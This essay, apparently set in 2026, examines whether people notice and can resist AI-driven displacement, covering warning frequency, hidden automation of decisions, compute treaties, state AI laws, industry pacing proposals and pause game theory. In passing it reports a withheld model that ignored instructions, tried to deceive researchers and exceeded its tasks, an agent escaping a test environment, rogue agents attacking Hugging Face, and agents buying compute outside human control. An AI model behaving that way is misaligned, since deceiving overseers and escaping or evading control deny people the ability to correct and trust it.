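Yudkowsky's central claim was about timing, and it holds up well on that point. Events before August 2026 had not brought Anthropic's staff and the public to similar expectations for 2030.

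Cotra thinks this might be the last warning this clear, because later agents could hide their activities better. Faster progress may also reduce the number of warnings. Suppose that once AI reaches a tenth of a dangerous level of ability, a serious incident happens every four months. If its abilities double every six months, it takes about 20 months to reach that level, and people get about five warnings. If they double every two months, people get one or two. The number might not fall if incidents come with each new model instead of at regular intervals, but people would still have less time to learn from each one.

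### Changes without an event

Whether people notice a change also depends on how it is presented. In a 2025 study by Grace Liu, Jake Snell and colleagues, some participants saw a town's winter temperatures over several decades, and others saw only whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both records reflected the same warming. Participants who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town higher, apparently because they saw a sudden shift in the record. The effect was moderate. A randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

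A chart of test scores is like the temperature record, while the break-in at Hugging Face is a distinct event, like the winter when the lake didn't freeze. Speed helps people notice AI when it makes such events more frequent, whether they are break-ins, department closures or machines doing tasks that none could do a year earlier. A fast change can still go unnoticed if it produces no such events.

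The transfer of decisions to AI, which is central to gradual disempowerment, can easily happen quickly without outsiders noticing. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research within months, but outsiders know this only because the company measured it and published the result.

Most organisations don't measure this, and their ordinary records may not reveal it. At a bank, for example, AI might recommend whether to approve each loan, with an employee making the final decision. In January the employees might overrule 10 of every 100 recommendations, and by December only one. Every file has an employee's signature on it, so the signatures don't show whether the AI improved or the employees stopped reading the applications.

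To find out who is making the decisions, the bank could slip in 50 recommendations that it knows are wrong. If the employees catch 45, they are still making the decisions, but if they catch only five, the AI is making most of them. The test works whether the change took one year or twenty.

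## Does noticing make displacement easier to resist?

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, but thinking so doesn't slow it down. A group that wants to resist displacement also needs:

- a body that can act for the whole group
- a means of slowing the newcomer
- agreement among those who gain from carrying on, or some way to make them comply.

Neanderthals probably had none of these. They lived in small bands scattered from Spain to Siberia, and no band could make a promise on behalf of the others. They also had nothing to withhold, because *Homo sapiens* found their own food and raised their own children. A Neanderthal band that drove off one group of newcomers did nothing to stop the next. If Chris Stringer is right that fertile Neanderthals were joining *Homo sapiens* groups, those who left may even have lived better as a result, while their old bands shrank.

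People today have governments, and AI systems depend on people for chips, buildings and electricity. No earlier hominin could switch its competitor off.

### What could weaken the off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that relies on this dependence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments would track AI chips, cap the computation used in a training run and ban some kinds of research. The institute thinks the treaty would work if governments adopted it now, but says they lack the political will and that new ways of building AI could make it less effective.

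The research ban is there because developers could still improve AI through better data and algorithms if governments controlled only chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about a thirty-sixth as many in two years, so a fixed cap would allow much stronger models every year. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 already took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

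The number of developers matters too. OpenAI expects today's most advanced abilities to spread well beyond a few companies, partly through open models that anyone can download. Suppose each developer able to build a dangerous system has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all of them hold back is 73% with three such developers and 35% with ten.

AI systems might also get their own electricity and chips. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a scenario from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which AI agents earn money and buy computing power outside human control. Governments could still put pressure on the sellers, but that is harder than ordering one company to shut down one system.

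Dependence on AI is a more ordinary problem. People may still be able to switch AI off but find that they would lose too much by doing so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. A company that stopped using its models would lose much of its ability to write software, including software for safety research. Hugging Face also relied on AI tools to work out what had happened in the July break-in. Switching AI off is least disruptive early on, when people also have the least reason to do it.

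### What companies have held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

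The company noticed a problem and gave up a product because of it, as one would want. But it had planned that release for October, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited a few weeks longer than planned for a new flagship model.

Holding back a release also doesn't stop a company from building stronger models and using them itself. In early December, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research, the models a company keeps for its own use matter most.

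At least once, OpenAI has gone further than withholding a product. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost". A company can accept such a disadvantage for a while, but probably not for years while its rivals continue.

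### Laws and ballots

Three American states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Main requirements | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
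| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |

These laws mostly help people notice. Amodei, whose company supported all three, calls them transparency laws. He now wants governments to be able to block a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its July 2026 rate.

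A reporting deadline would have added little after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took about ten weeks to realise it was responsible, then announced this within about a day. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened those ten weeks.

Voters have opposed data centers instead. On 3 November 2026, local ballots in ten states included 41 measures to restrict them, by a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

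Opposition to data centers is the clearest case so far of the public using its control over something AI needs, though few of the stated reasons had to do with displacement. Amodei thinks this hostility is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If so, voters are using the power they have, but it doesn't let them choose which uses of AI to stop. A town can't block the training of a dangerous model and still allow a hospital's diagnostic system if both run in the same building. The developer can also build in the next county or abroad.

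### Attempts at joint limits

A company that slows down alone falls behind, so the companies have begun to discuss slowing down together. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety research before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two require agreement from people outside the company, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

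In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. The objection doesn't make the plan wrong, since a rule that suits the leader can still be good, but it does mean that someone else should set the limits and check compliance.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

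Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The calculation works like this:

1. Before each word, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Call the probability it gave to the word that actually came next p.
2. The average of −ln p over a long text is the model's loss.
3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

If p is always one in ten, the loss is 2.3 and the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing blindly among ten words. Better models have lower perplexity.

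Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes these drawbacks.

The most serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect what models gain from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and get rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it is the weaker model.

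Kaplan also thinks that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies to do more of the second, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. He wants developers to also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

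Kaplan's examples make a strong case against using loss alone. But loss may still be a better basis for a limit than computing power, because it reflects gains in efficiency that a cap on operations would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who makes this point.

Governments have mostly produced voluntary agreements. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that the accord created no legally binding rules.

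Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, so the signatories can't act for everyone who matters.

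Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but he can't impose such a framework.

### Why rivals find it hard to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a November statement calling it "not a safe AI company" cited that decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

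One can read the February decision as a betrayal or as an admission that a company facing competition was never going to keep a promise to stop alone. Either way, people who rely on a company's promise to pause have to ask whether the company will keep it when pausing would hurt its business.

Companies that ask for rules may also fund campaigns for weaker ones. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had pointed to OpenAI executives' links with Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. Brockman, one of those executives, co-wrote the November proposal.

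Between countries, part of the problem is time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, and at first 81% of its progress comes from the leader. If only the leader stops, the follower has fewer new ideas to pick up as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. This gives the leader some room for one pause.

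If both countries pause, each has to worry that the other will secretly resume. Inspectors can deter this as long as a country has time to respond after they discover the cheating. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could advance. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. Once this time drops below about 6.9 months, one of the countries would lose more from the inspections needed to deter cheating than it would gain from the agreement.

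That happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost means the agreement can't hold even at the start. Under Plan A from the AI Futures Project, one proposal that Gan considers, the United States and China would pause for five years.

The figures in months depend on invented payoffs and shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The mechanism is more convincing. A pause on AI research alone becomes harder to keep as chips accumulate, so an agreement would last longer if it also limited new chips and data centers. The local ballots are a step toward such limits, but only on the American side.

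### Could people resist too much?

Robin Hanson, who thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of change, worries that people who see change coming will resist it too much. He thinks people usually put up with change because they don't believe in it until it arrives. When they see a strange future clearly, they become uncomfortable and want to prevent it. Hanson fears that language models have shown people such a future, and that they may vote to stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress ends. His example is nuclear energy, which he thinks the public saw coming about fifty years ago and rejected.

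The history of nuclear power supports part of this, because it shows that a frightened public can block something that would have saved lives. Per unit of electricity, nuclear power has caused roughly a thousandth as many deaths as coal, according to Our World in Data, whose figures include the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Germany still decided after Fukushima to close its reactors early. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced them killed about 1,100 people a year.

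The American case is weaker evidence because opposition added delays and costs but wasn't the only reason reactor orders fell. They collapsed after 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. France began a huge building programme in 1974 and eventually got about 70% of its electricity from reactors, although its people could see the spread of nuclear power coming as clearly as Americans could.

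A country that rejects nuclear reactors can change its mind 20 years later, though it loses something by waiting. People who lose control to AI may not be able to regain it, so rushing AI by mistake is worse than delaying it by mistake.

Delay can still do great harm. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. A year's delay would then lead to 20 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than were lost only if it reduced the risk of human extinction by at least 0.24 percentage points. Someone who accepts Paul Christiano's estimates of the risk of AI takeover would probably think a well-used year could reduce the risk that much, but Hanson, who considers a sudden takeover unlikely, might not.

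The effects of resistance also depend on what people block. Drug regulators already take seven to eight years to approve a typical treatment, and Amodei worries that AI will design more drugs than they can handle. Rules that slow the training of the most powerful models wouldn't necessarily delay those drugs, but a general backlash against AI could. The data-center votes look more like a general backlash than like rules for the most powerful models. No major country has voted to stop AI, so Hanson's larger fear has not come true so far.

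### Is this fast enough?

METR's time horizon has grown 6.9-fold a year since 2023. The table shows how much the models would improve on that measure while people waited for each of three responses, if that trend continued.

| Response | Wait | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves one model and releases the next | 7 weeks | 1.3-fold |
| UN framework, if countries finish it on time | 1 year | 6.9-fold |
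| Illinois passes its law and audits begin | About 18 months | 18-fold |

Companies can respond within weeks, though they have the most to lose by stopping. Governments can bind everyone in their territory, but doing so takes years, as it did with the EU's AI Act.

Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. New York's reporting rules will be in force before that period ends, but the UN's deadline and the first Illinois audits come after it. If he is right, the responses that might constrain such a swarm are too slow. They might arrive in time if the danger comes three or four years later than he warned, provided they have become binding limits by then.

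At the current pace, the responses look too slow, seemingly mostly because of how they are designed. Most of them produce information, and nobody has yet agreed on what action would follow if the information were alarming.

Future incidents could show whether this is changing. If a developer itself caught the next group of rogue agents within a day or two, before they reached anyone else's computers, detection would have sped up faster than the models did.

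Deliberate slowing should also appear in measures of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI ability rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before, and its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. A slowdown alone wouldn't prove that it was deliberate, because developers might have run short of chips or ideas. It would be more convincing if a company had a stronger model ready to train when it reached a shared limit, and neither it nor its rivals went ahead.
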